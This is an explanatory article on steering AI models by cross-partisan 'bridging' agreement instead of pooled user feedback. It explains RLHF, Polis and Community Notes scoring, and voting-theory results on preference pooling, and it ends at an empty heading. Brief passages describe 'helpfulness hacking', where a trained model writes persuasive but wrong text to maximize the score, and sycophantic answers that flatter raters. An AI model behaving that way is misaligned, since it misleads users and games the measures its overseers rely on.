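# Steering AI models by cross-partisan agreement instead of raw user feedback

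## What raw user feedback and cross-partisan agreement are

Steering an AI model by cross-partisan agreement means rewarding the answers that people who usually disagree both rate well. The more common practice is to reward whatever users click on, vote up or prefer on average. The idea comes from online public consultations and social media, where designers wanted to highlight comments and corrections that more than one political camp could accept. Training language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on this signal is much newer, so most of the evidence comes from systems in which people rate short texts and no language model is trained on the ratings.

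### How ratings change a model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of actual answers and use those as a stand-in, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives one reason it works so well: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. The loop runs roughly like this:

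1. The language model writes one or more answers to a prompt, and people rate or compare them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, and training adjusts it until the answers people liked better tend to get the higher numbers.
3. The language model writes many new answers. The reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scores well.
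4. Developers collect fresh ratings on the changed model's answers and go round again. Meta gathered the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 such stages.

In step 3, the reward model's predictions replace human judgment, so anything that skewed the original ratings can carry over into the language model. A preference also gives fairly little information. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only had to be better than the others shown, and all of the answers may have been wrong.

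A reward model can learn only from what developers record. If they merge everyone's ratings into one dataset without recording which person or group each rating came from, they have pooled preferences. A reward model trained on pooled preferences can learn that about 60% of raters liked a certain kind of answer, but not whether those raters came from across the political spectrum or all from one end of it.

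### Clicks, thumbs and comparisons

Raw user feedback covers clicks, time spent, thumbs-up votes and pairwise choices that a system's operators count without regard to who gave them. What a person has to do to give these signals varies widely.

Users provide engagement data without having to make a deliberate judgment. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes how social media feeds use it. The software predicts how likely a user is to click on, comment on or share each post, then ranks posts by a weighted sum of those predictions. Ovadya and Thorburn grant that such behavior is often a decent guide to what people want. But ranking by engagement also rewards posts that mislead or outrage, because people click on those too. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents of these signals would be long conversations and frequent return visits.

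A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote explicitly rates a single answer. According to Lambert, it is one of the most common ways to collect feedback on models already in use. Some training algorithms can learn from these votes without a second answer for comparison. The weakness is that the votes come only from users who choose to press the button, when they feel pleased or annoyed. In 2025, OpenAI had problems after adding this kind of signal to the training of its GPT-4o model.

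In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. They often rate the answers on a scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and reduced each result to a win or loss before training the reward model. ChatGPT occasionally shows ordinary users two answers and asks them to choose, but professional workforces produce most of the preference data for the best-known models, so the "user" in raw user feedback is often a paid worker.

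Paying raters doesn't remove the biases, several of which Lambert lists. Raters favor longer answers and give too much weight to the opening words. They also reward sycophantic answers, which flatter them or agree with their stated beliefs, even at the expense of truth. This last bias matters a lot on political questions, because if each rater leans towards the answer that matches their own side, the combined ratings partly measure which side had more raters.

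### Where bridging comes from

Bridging means scoring an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. It identifies these people from their past ratings, so nobody has to declare a party. If two people have rated most earlier items in opposite ways and both like this one, their agreement counts for more than that of two people who always give the same ratings.

The term "bridging-based ranking" goes back to Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology platforms, who made the case for it in a working paper and then in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* in May 2022. Ovadya objected that engagement-based ranking rewards politicians and journalists with attention for being divisive. The 2023 paper with Luke Thorburn defines bridging broadly, as anything that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, so a good human facilitator counts as well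 as an algorithm. Ovadya and Thorburn use "diverse approval" for something narrower, approval from people who would normally disagree, and this is the part of bridging that can serve as a training signal. An item can have diverse approval without majority approval, and people don't need to agree with its content, only to respond well to it. Diverse approval is also different from simply showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests makes relations worse.

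The technique is older than its name. Polis, an open-source tool for large public consultations, dates from 2012, and *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. The software stores the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides the participants into two to five opinion groups based on their positions on the map. For every statement, it estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares, so low agreement in any one group lowers the result, however large the other groups are. Small and colleagues present this "group-aware consensus" as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. Taiwan used Polis to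 work out rules for Uber and Airbnb, among other things.

Before the 2013 federal election, an Australian site called YourView gave participants a credibility rating that depended mainly on how much support their comments drew from people on the other side of the issue. It used the ratings to weight opinion on policy proposals.

### Common ground, brigading and polarization

People recommend bridging for at least three different reasons, and success at one of them does not imply success at the others.

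The most modest hope for scoring by cross-partisan agreement is that it finds common ground by ranking highest a comment or answer that both sides like. This seems plausible almost by construction, provided such an item exists. But almost anything can win approval from both sides. Ovadya and Thorburn worry about cat videos, which everybody likes but which don't improve debate, and about a prejudice that people on the left and right share.

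A second hope is resistance to brigading, coordinated voting by a group to push an item up or down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a social media account called Shadow of Ezra that posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A correction written by users earned a "helpful" rating about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the correction unhelpful, and about a day later the correction lost its "helpful" rating. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another.

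A campaign like that needs only enough votes to sway a plain vote count. Bridging should make it harder, because the score discounts support or opposition that comes from only one side of a dispute, and a crowd that always votes together looks like one side. The team that built the system behind these corrections had this in mind. In Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with that team, the engineer Jay Baxter says that once the code and data are public "you can't just naively add up the votes". But an attacker can also run accounts that pose as opponents and then have them agree. This tactic, called synthetic consensus, is a threat specific to bridging. The Telegram case also happened on a platform that already used a bridging score, so the protection is only partial.

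The most ambitious hope for bridging is that it reduces polarization, but the word is used in three senses. Ideological polarization is distance between policy positions. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, which surveys commonly measure by asking people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. The third kind is found only in ratings, and is how sharply raters split along the same lines from one item to the next. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) studies this third kind, analyzing how contributors to a rating system behaved around the time its algorithm changed. One kind of polarization can fall without the others falling. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an experiment in which a single intervention lowered partisan animosity but raised support for partisan violence.

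Not everyone wants polarization reduced, either. Clyde (2022) objected to Ovadya's working paper in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. *Bridging Systems* defends the aim as better conflict, not making everyone believe the same things. For training a model, division among raters matters most directly, since their ratings become the reward. A model could give answers that both sides accept without making anyone like the other party more.

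### Community Notes

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches short explanations to misleading posts. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which first approved notes by an 84% supermajority and switched to bridging in March 2022. Volunteer contributors write the notes, and since September 2025 outside developers' AI programs may propose them too. Only human contributors rate notes, as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe three statuses. Notes that are Currently Rated Helpful appear under the post for everyone, those that are Currently Rated Not Helpful do not, and those on which raters have reached no consensus stay at Needs More Ratings. A note's status locks two weeks after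 the note is created. According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the system has about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and only about 9% of notes ever reach the public. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted or tested their own versions.

The copies differ in ways that affect what the ratings mean. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a system close to X's for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, in which a contributor's ratings start to count only after they have submitted ten. Meta publishes notes in the United States and began tests in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. TikTok kept its professional fact-checkers and added "Footnotes", which started with nearly 80,000 qualified contributors (Presser, 2025, *Rolling out TikTok Footnotes in the US*). On YouTube, users write the notes and third-party evaluators rate them, according to its *Write notes on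 videos* page. The same evaluators assess YouTube's search results and recommendations. X has also tried the principle on likes. Social Media Today reported a pilot in which contributors with a range of viewpoints rate posts that are getting early likes, to help develop a way to find posts that appeal across perspectives.

None of this trains a model by itself. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes a way to do that, called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), which keeps the RLHF loop but replaces the reward. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would each judge a note, and the system would combine those predictions into an expected bridging score, which would serve as the language model's reward. RLCF would therefore train on predicted approval, whereas Community Notes on X requires actual approval from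 people who tend to disagree.

### What would count as success

To be worth the trouble, bridging would have to produce answers that people on each side like better than those produced using raw user feedback. The sides should be measured separately, since a higher average can hide a loss for the smaller group. Bridging should also make manipulation require more accounts, take more time to build believable rating histories, or carry a higher risk of detection, and it should not make answers less accurate.

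Accuracy needs a separate test because the score doesn't measure it. Poynter (2025) made this complaint about Community Notes, whose only metric of success is whether people with various perspectives found a note helpful. Baxter and colleagues reply that people who have disagreed substantially tend to agree on a note only when it is very accurate. That may well be true of notes that volunteers write, but it is less obviously true of text from a model trained to maximize the score. Li and colleagues themselves warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong.

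Community Notes also leaves many fact-checked posts without a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a community note on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta answers that it now labels twice as many posts a day as its old fact-checking program did. Both can be true if users write notes about different claims from the ones professionals check. So a rating system can be right about nearly everything it publishes and still leave most of the false claims on a given list without a note. A chatbot, however, has to reply somehow when a user asks about a disputed claim, even if only to decline, and a reward built on agreement has to rank the possible replies even when the two sides would not both approve of any of them.

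## How scoring rules turn the same ratings into different winners

Suppose 100 people, 70 on side L and 30 on side R, each mark whether they approve of three answers to the same political question. All 70 L raters approve of answer A, but only 3 of the 30 R raters do. Answer B gets 49 approvals from L and 20 from R, or 70% and about 67%. Answer C gets 40% on each side.

| Answer | L approval | R approval | Overall approval | Lowest group's approval | Product of the two rates | Gap between sides |
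|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 10% | 73% | 10% | 0.10 | 90 points |
| B | 70% | 67% | 69% | 67% | 0.47 | 3 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.16 | 0 points |

Pooled preferences can show only overall approval, which puts A first by four points. That lead depends on how many raters came from each side. If L made up less than about 65% of the raters, B would win without anyone changing their mind. With equal numbers on each side, A would get 55% and B 68%.

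### The lowest group and the product

Max-min agreement scores an item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used it in 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They write a(s, G) for the share of group G that agrees with statement s, and the score is the smallest of these shares:

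a_min(s) = min over all groups G of a(s, G)

B wins with 67%, C comes second with 40% and A is last with 10%. The sizes of the groups no longer matter directly, but individual raters now have very unequal influence. If one R rater changes their vote on B, its score moves by 3.3 points, but a change by one L rater has no effect because R is the lower group either way. Konya and colleagues had good reason to accept this, since they expected uneven turnout and wanted each side to have equal influence anyway. But a language model trained on this score would get no reward for improving an answer only for the side that already liked it more.

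The minimum is also harder to satisfy when there are more groups. Konya and colleagues worried that once they also split people by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridged the main divide could fail because of one small subgroup. That subgroup's low approval might not be real, because participants voted on only some of the statements and software estimated their other votes. So they also ran the Community Notes model, described below, and kept statements that did well on either score. A language model then condensed these into a final set, in which every statement won at least 84% agreement on every side.

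Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, which puts the three answers in the same order. However, multiplying lets high approval from one side partly make up for low approval from the other. An answer approved by 90% of one side and 50% of the other scores 0.45, while an answer approved by 60% of each side scores 0.36. Max-min agreement would rank the second answer higher.

Polis adjusts the raw rates by adding 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes in each group, according to the Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind the software. A group with no votes therefore counts as one half. For B this gives 50/72 × 21/32, or 0.46, and the order of the three answers stays the same, but the adjustment makes a big difference when there are few votes. A statement with one agree vote from each of two groups, and no other votes, scores 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44,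 which is almost as high as B's score, although 69 people approved of B. This is less of a problem for Polis partly because it shows new statements to participants more often, as Small and colleagues explain, so a high score based on a few early votes usually doesn't last. A system that publishes corrections to millions of people has more reason to be careful, and Community Notes handles small samples differently.

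### Maximum equal approval

C has the most even approval of the three answers, but more people on both sides like B, so it is hard to see why anyone would choose C over B. A definition of balance has to rule out such a choice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this by defining political neutrality for AI answers as "maximum equal approval".

Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two opposing groups give to answer y when the prompt is x. Now discard every answer that could be improved on for free, meaning that some other answer gets higher approval from one group and at least as much from the other. The answers that survive make up the Pareto frontier, P(x). Maximum equal approval is the answer on the frontier with the least imbalance:

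y* = the y in P(x) that minimizes f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y))

Here f is some measure of imbalance, and the study uses the plain difference |s₁ − s₂|. In the example, B beats C on both sides, so C is not on the frontier. A is on the frontier because no other answer gets 100% from L. A has a gap of 90 points and B has a gap of 3, so B wins. If the definition only minimized the gap, C would win, and a refusal that nobody on either side approved of would do just as well.

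Without B, C is back on the frontier because it does better than A among R raters. It then wins on maximum equal approval, on max-min agreement and on the product, although only 40 of the 100 people approve of it and 73 approve of A. Scores like these can only rank answers that a person or model has written. If a model in training never produces anything like B, the reward will push it towards C.

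Stray and colleagues allow several versions of f, including the difference between the two approval scores, their ratio, and the lower of the two (to be maximized). In theory the choice hardly matters. Along the frontier, more approval from one side always means less from the other. So if the frontier has no gaps, and each side has the higher approval score somewhere along it, the frontier crosses the line of equal approval exactly once, and all these versions pick that point.

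With only a few real answers, there may be no exact tie, and the versions can then pick different winners. Suppose one answer gets 80% from one side and 52% from the other, while a second gets 50% and 55%. The difference rule picks the second answer, even though the first scores 30 points higher on one side and only 3 points lower on the other. Max-min agreement picks the first. Stray and colleagues found that other versions of f gave similar results on their data, so such disagreements may be rare in practice.

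The measure of approval also matters. Stray and colleagues group people by their position on the issue, not by party. They then convert a five-point scale to numbers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree" and take the average. An answer that everyone rates at the midpoint gets 0.5 from both sides, but it would get zero if they counted only the people who actively approved.

### The Community Notes model

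Each of the scores above requires dividing people into groups. Community Notes instead places every rater on a continuous scale, and it has to do so with very little overlap in the notes they rate. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written by the Twitter team that built the system, reports that in the pilot the median note had 4 ratings and the median rater had rated 8 notes. Most pairs of raters had probably never rated the same note, so the system couldn't simply compare raters in pairs.

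The team used matrix factorization, a method that explains each rating by traits of the rater, traits of the item and the match between them. A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global intercept, which captures how generous ratings are in general.
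- i_u is the rater's own intercept, or leniency. Someone who marks nearly everything helpful has a high i_u, so their approval says little about any particular note.
- f_u is the rater factor and f_n is the note factor. They place the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement. When both have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. When the signs differ, it goes down.
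- i_n is the note intercept, the part of a note's support that neither leniency nor sides can explain. This is the note's helpfulness score.

In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls these terms a user's "friendliness", a note's "helpfulness", and a "polarity" for each user and note. In the version that X runs, each polarity is a single number, so there is only one line of disagreement and the dot product is ordinary multiplication. Nobody specifies what the line should mean, but when Buterin ran the public code on the public data, negative values corresponded roughly to left-leaning and positive values to right-leaning, at least for notes in English.

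Matrix factorization is better known from film recommendations, where the match between viewer and film is used to predict what that viewer will like. Community Notes instead uses the match term to keep one-sided support out of the score.

To find all these values, the program minimizes an error summed over the ratings that people actually gave, plus penalties:

Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

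The squared part penalizes bad predictions. The other two parts, known as regularization, penalize large values and account for most of the system's caution. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i to 0.15 and λ_f to 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size. As a result, the program attributes a pattern of ratings to people's sides as far as it can before it raises a note's intercept. The team wanted this because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

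The program starts with rough values and adjusts them in small steps that reduce the total. X repeats this every hour for about 9 million values, according to Laprevotte. Buterin points out that because the model multiplies unknown values by each other, the problem can have several solutions, and a tiny change in the ratings may make the program switch from one to another.

### Why the intercept is a midpoint

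A rater's factor and leniency depend on everything they have rated, so a single note hardly changes them. If we treat them as known, only i_n and f_n are left to find for each note. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gaming Consensus* that this amounts to fitting a straight line. Each rater's factor goes on the horizontal axis, and their rating minus μ and i_u goes on the vertical axis. The slope of the best line is the note factor, f_n. Its height at zero is the note intercept, i_n, which is the rating expected from someone on neither side, minus μ and i_u.

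Now put all the L raters at −1 and all the R raters at +1. Ignore the penalties, and for the moment set μ and every i_u to zero. The line predicts i_n − f_n for everyone in L and i_n + f_n for everyone in R. Within a group, the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the group's average rating. With two groups and two unknowns, the line can match both averages exactly:

i_n − f_n = L's average

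i_n + f_n = R's average

Adding the two equations and halving gives

i_n = (L's average + R's average) / 2

The intercept is the midpoint of the two group averages. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the slope, f_n, which is half the difference when L's average is subtracted from R's. Neither depends on the group sizes, so adding a thousand L raters with the same approval rate would not move the line.

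For A, the midpoint of 100% and 10% is 0.55, and the slope is −0.45. B has a midpoint of about 0.68 and a slope close to zero, and C has a midpoint of 0.40 and a slope of exactly zero. B wins again, but A now beats C. Without B, the midpoint would put A first, while max-min agreement, the product and maximum equal approval would all put C first.

The midpoint and max-min agreement can also rank two fairly popular answers differently. If one answer gets 100% from L and 50% from R, and another gets 70% from each, the first has the higher midpoint, 0.75 to 0.70, but the second wins under max-min agreement, 70% to 50%, and under maximum equal approval. Their products are nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.49.

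A midpoint lets each extra point of approval from one side offset a point lost from the other. If a developer used it as a reward, a language model could score higher by losing 20 points of approval from R and gaining 30 from L. Someone who hears that a model "trains on cross-partisan agreement" should probably ask which formula is used to measure agreement.

Buterin wasn't sure that the model gives lower scores to polarizing notes, so he ran a simplified version for 100 rounds on artificial ratings. "Good" notes got +2 from users of the same political tribe and 0 from the other. "Good but extra polarizing" notes got +4 and −2. Both kinds have a midpoint of 1, so they should have tied under the two-point calculation above, but the good notes ended up with an average score of 0.30 and the polarizing ones with 0.22. That calculation must leave something out, most likely the effect of the penalties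 combined with an uneven mix of raters on each note.

### From the midpoint to a published note

A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to become Currently Rated Helpful. In the original system, a note with an intercept of −0.08 or lower became Currently Rated Not Helpful, and a note in between stayed at Needs More Ratings. The midpoints can be compared with 0.40 only after subtracting the global intercept (μ) and the raters' average leniency (the average i_u). Selvam and colleagues put each at about 0.17 on X. Subtracting the total of 0.34 from the midpoints leaves A with 0.21, B with 0.34 and C with 0.06.

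None of the three answers would be made public, including B, which about two thirds of each side approved of. With average raters, the midpoint has to reach 0.74, and the penalties raise that requirement further. The answer approved by 100% of one side and 50% of the other would score 0.41, just above the threshold, while the one approved by 70% of each side would score 0.36 and miss it.

#### Notes with few ratings

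X's program scales its penalties by the average number of ratings per note across the whole dataset, as Selvam and colleagues explain. The penalties are therefore the same for a note with 5 ratings as for one with 5,000, and they shrink the score of the note with 5 far more. If they grew with the number of ratings on each note, they would shrink every score by a similar proportion.

Laprevotte works out what this means. It is as if every note started life with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If k is the number of real ratings, and r̄ is the average of what remains of them after subtracting μ, the raters' leniency and the match term, then

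i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

To reach 0.40, a note needs an r̄ of 0.44 with 100 ratings, 0.58 with 20, and 0.76 with 10. A "helpful" vote from an average rater on a note with no slant leaves only 0.66 after the subtraction, so ten such votes aren't enough to publish a note even if they are unanimous, and fourteen are needed.

Many notes seem to stay unpublished because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every test in a rebuilt version of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had a high enough average but too few ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day. In late 2025, X added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model first evaluates them.

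Under this formula, a "helpful" vote can lower a note's score, as Laprevotte also describes. A new rating raises the score only if what remains after the subtractions is higher than the note's current intercept. If a very lenient rater has an i_u of 0.50, their "helpful" vote leaves 1 − 0.17 − 0.50, or 0.33, so it lowers the score of a note at 0.40. In some situations a "not helpful" vote can raise a score, which is useful to an attacker.

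#### When only one side votes

The unequal penalties matter most when all the ratings come from one side. Suppose very many L raters at −1 all mark a note helpful, and nobody from R has voted. Each vote leaves 0.66 to explain. All the data sit at a single point on the horizontal axis, and any number of lines pass through one point, so the ratings alone can't determine whether the note is good or just pleases L. The penalties therefore determine how the 0.66 is split. Because intercepts are penalized five times as heavily as factors, the total penalty is lowest with one sixth in the intercept and five sixths in the match between rater and note. The note scores 0.11, and more votes from raters at −1 can't raise it above that.

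This protection weakens as the crowd gets closer to the middle. If the same unanimous crowd sat at −0.3 instead of −1, the split with the smallest penalty would give an intercept of about 0.46, which is over the threshold. X would still reject the note under another test, which requires the note factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5, because here it would be about −0.68. Published notes also need at least four helpful ratings from raters on each side of zero.

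In the worked example, A's slope of −0.45 was within the limit on the note factor only because L and R were unusually far apart, at −1 and +1. Selvam and colleagues report that most real rater factors lie between −0.5 and +0.5. Moving L and R to those two positions leaves every midpoint unchanged but doubles the slopes. A's slope becomes −0.90, far outside the limit. The answer with 100% and 50% lands exactly on the limit of −0.5 and also fails, although its intercept was high enough. Published notes should therefore have rather more even support than the midpoint formula alone would suggest.

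#### Filters and moving thresholds

The program also excludes some raters. In the original design, it fitted the model once, gave the notes provisional labels, and compared each rater's early votes with those labels. It then dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly, and fitted the model again. Wojcik and colleagues report that this removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings in the pilot. The resulting score measures agreement among people whose judgment tends to match the final result. The filter should keep out careless and hostile raters, but it could also exclude honest ones who often disagree with everyone else.

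The threshold can change. A note that has become Currently Rated Helpful generally keeps that status until it falls below 0.39, which prevents small changes in its score from repeatedly changing its status. If many raters give the same reason for finding a note unhelpful, such as missing or unreliable sources, the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.50. By Buterin's count, the whole program had 6,282 lines of code in 2023. Copying the intercept into a reward for a language model would be fairly easy, but it would be much harder to copy all the rules around it, several of which depend on raters' stated reasons or on how a note's ratings change over time.

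Those rules can decide whether a note appears. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer complained that a critical note on a Chinese official's post had disappeared, and Elon Musk's business interests in China gave an obvious reason to suspect interference. Buterin ran the code and traced the note through the public data. Of its first 50 ratings, 40 were "helpful" and 9 "not helpful", but later raters liked it less. Enough "not helpful" ratings had accumulated to trigger a rule that raised the score the note needed above the usual threshold.

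## What proofs show about pooling everyone's preferences

To train a reward model on pairwise choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn many choices into one number per answer.

### One scale for everyone

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score u and predicts how often raters will choose answer a over answer b:

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The predicted chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored response about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

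The formula assumes that all raters share one underlying scale and that any disagreement is noise. If 60% of raters choose option a over option b, the formula scores a about 0.4 higher than b, whether every rater was close to undecided or 60% were certain of a and 40% were equally certain of b. On a political question, the second case is at least as likely as the first.

### Pooled choices become a Borda count

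Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved what the scores measure when there is hidden context. With unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random, the scores rank answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule:

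BC(a) = the average, over all answers b, of P(a over b)

The Borda count depends on how often an answer wins its comparisons, not on how strongly people prefer it. An answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win.

The proof includes a small example, retold here with 100 raters and three answers. The numbers are how much each answer is worth to each rater.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
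| 60 raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

X has more than twice the average value of Y, and 60 of the 100 raters prefer X to Y. Training still favors Y, because Y beats Z by 90 to 10 while X beats Z by only 60 to 40. X would win if Z were left out, so the result can depend on which losing answers are in the comparison.

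The outcome can also depend on whether raters are honest. If the 60 who love X pretend to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count drops to 0.40 and X wins. They can do this without extra accounts. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport preferences.

Y is not obviously the wrong choice, since 40 people get nothing from X. But giving little weight to strong feelings can do harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but a few lose information they badly need. The same researchers warn that a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

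Pooling is harmless in some cases. If the hidden differences between raters follow the same random pattern for every answer, and the pattern isn't too unusual, the Borda count and the average value give the same ranking. When the two rankings differ, a better algorithm can't always recover the ranking by average value. Suppose answer a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, b is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average value is 1 and it is better than a. In another, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1 and it is worse. Both populations split 50–50 between a and b, so no amount of pairwise data can tell them apart.

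Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on data in which some choices favored helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which. They tested these models on 187 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe answer higher in 25% of pairs, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This lowered the figure to 13% but reduced accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. Like bridging, this method marks down answers that divide raters, but it doesn't require information about who the raters are.

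### How much average value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much value users can lose when a model is trained on pooled preferences. It defines distortion as the highest average value any model could deliver if it were trained with full knowledge of how much each person values each answer, divided by the average value the trained model delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value they could have had. The proofs concern the worst case over all possible populations, so a typical population may do much better.

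The proofs assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The higher the parameter β, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. If someone would choose an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 in 1% of cases, β is about 4.6.

| Method | Worst-case distortion, free to choose any answer | Worst-case distortion, kept close to the starting model |
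|---|---|---|
| Any method, one choice per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Standard RLHF | between roughly β and a multiple of β² | grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |

Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head choices, rather than using a single score. With X, Y and Z, it would always give X, which beats each rival 60–40. When β is 4.6, it guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, the best guarantee possible for any method that uses one choice per person.

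Some loss is unavoidable because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so making a strong preference even stronger barely changes people's choices. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With β at 4.6, every comparison comes out close to 50–50. The first answer is worth about 2.3 times as much on average as any of the others, but it can't be identified from the data.

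Standard training can do far worse when the answers people compare differ from the answers the model can give. Developers normally keep a trained model close to the one they started with. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never writes, so the scores of the other two answers depend mainly on how often people prefer each of them to that one. One of the two is worth a little to nearly everybody, and the other is worth a lot to a tiny minority and nothing to the rest. Standard training picks the minority's answer, so pooling doesn't always favor the majority.

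That case is artificial. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training gets when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which they call a pressing question. They also note that a high average is not enough for fairness.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash learning guarantee to every group on a list set in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method can give different groups different answers. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Personalizing answers seems harmless for coffee, but doing so for elections would give up the aim of finding one answer that both sides accept.

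### Training for the worst-off group

An earlier line of work set out to protect minorities directly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the fact that pooled preferences are an average of each group's preferences, weighted by the group's share of the data. They compare a model trained on that average with one trained for a single group, and prove that the group's loss is at least

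constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They call this an impossibility result. The loss can't be zero for a group with distinctive preferences, and it has a higher floor for a smaller group. But the floor rises only from 0.80 to 0.98 times the same quantity when a group shrinks from 20% of raters to 2%, so distinctiveness may matter more than size. And any single model that serves two opposed groups will fall short of a model made for one of them, including the model that Chakraborty and colleagues propose.

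Their remedy has two stages:

1. Start with several reward models. Assign each rater to the one that best explains their choices, retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
2. At each step of training the language model, find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the model to raise it.

The first stage requires data showing which choices came from the same person, so it can't run on pooled preferences, but no one has to declare a group.

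Chakraborty and colleagues tested this using GPT-4 to simulate the raters. As the ratio of the two simulated groups rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. In one of three tests of the finished language models, GPT-4 preferred the 10:1 model to the untrained one 55% of the time when judging for the majority and 45% when judging for the minority. The max-min model got 58% and 60%, but it was trained on evenly split groups, so a fairer comparison is with the 1:1 model, which got 56% and 52%. The eight-point difference for the minority amounts to about four of the 50 test prompts. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also traces poor treatment of minorities to the averaged training objective.

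### Answers in proportion to support

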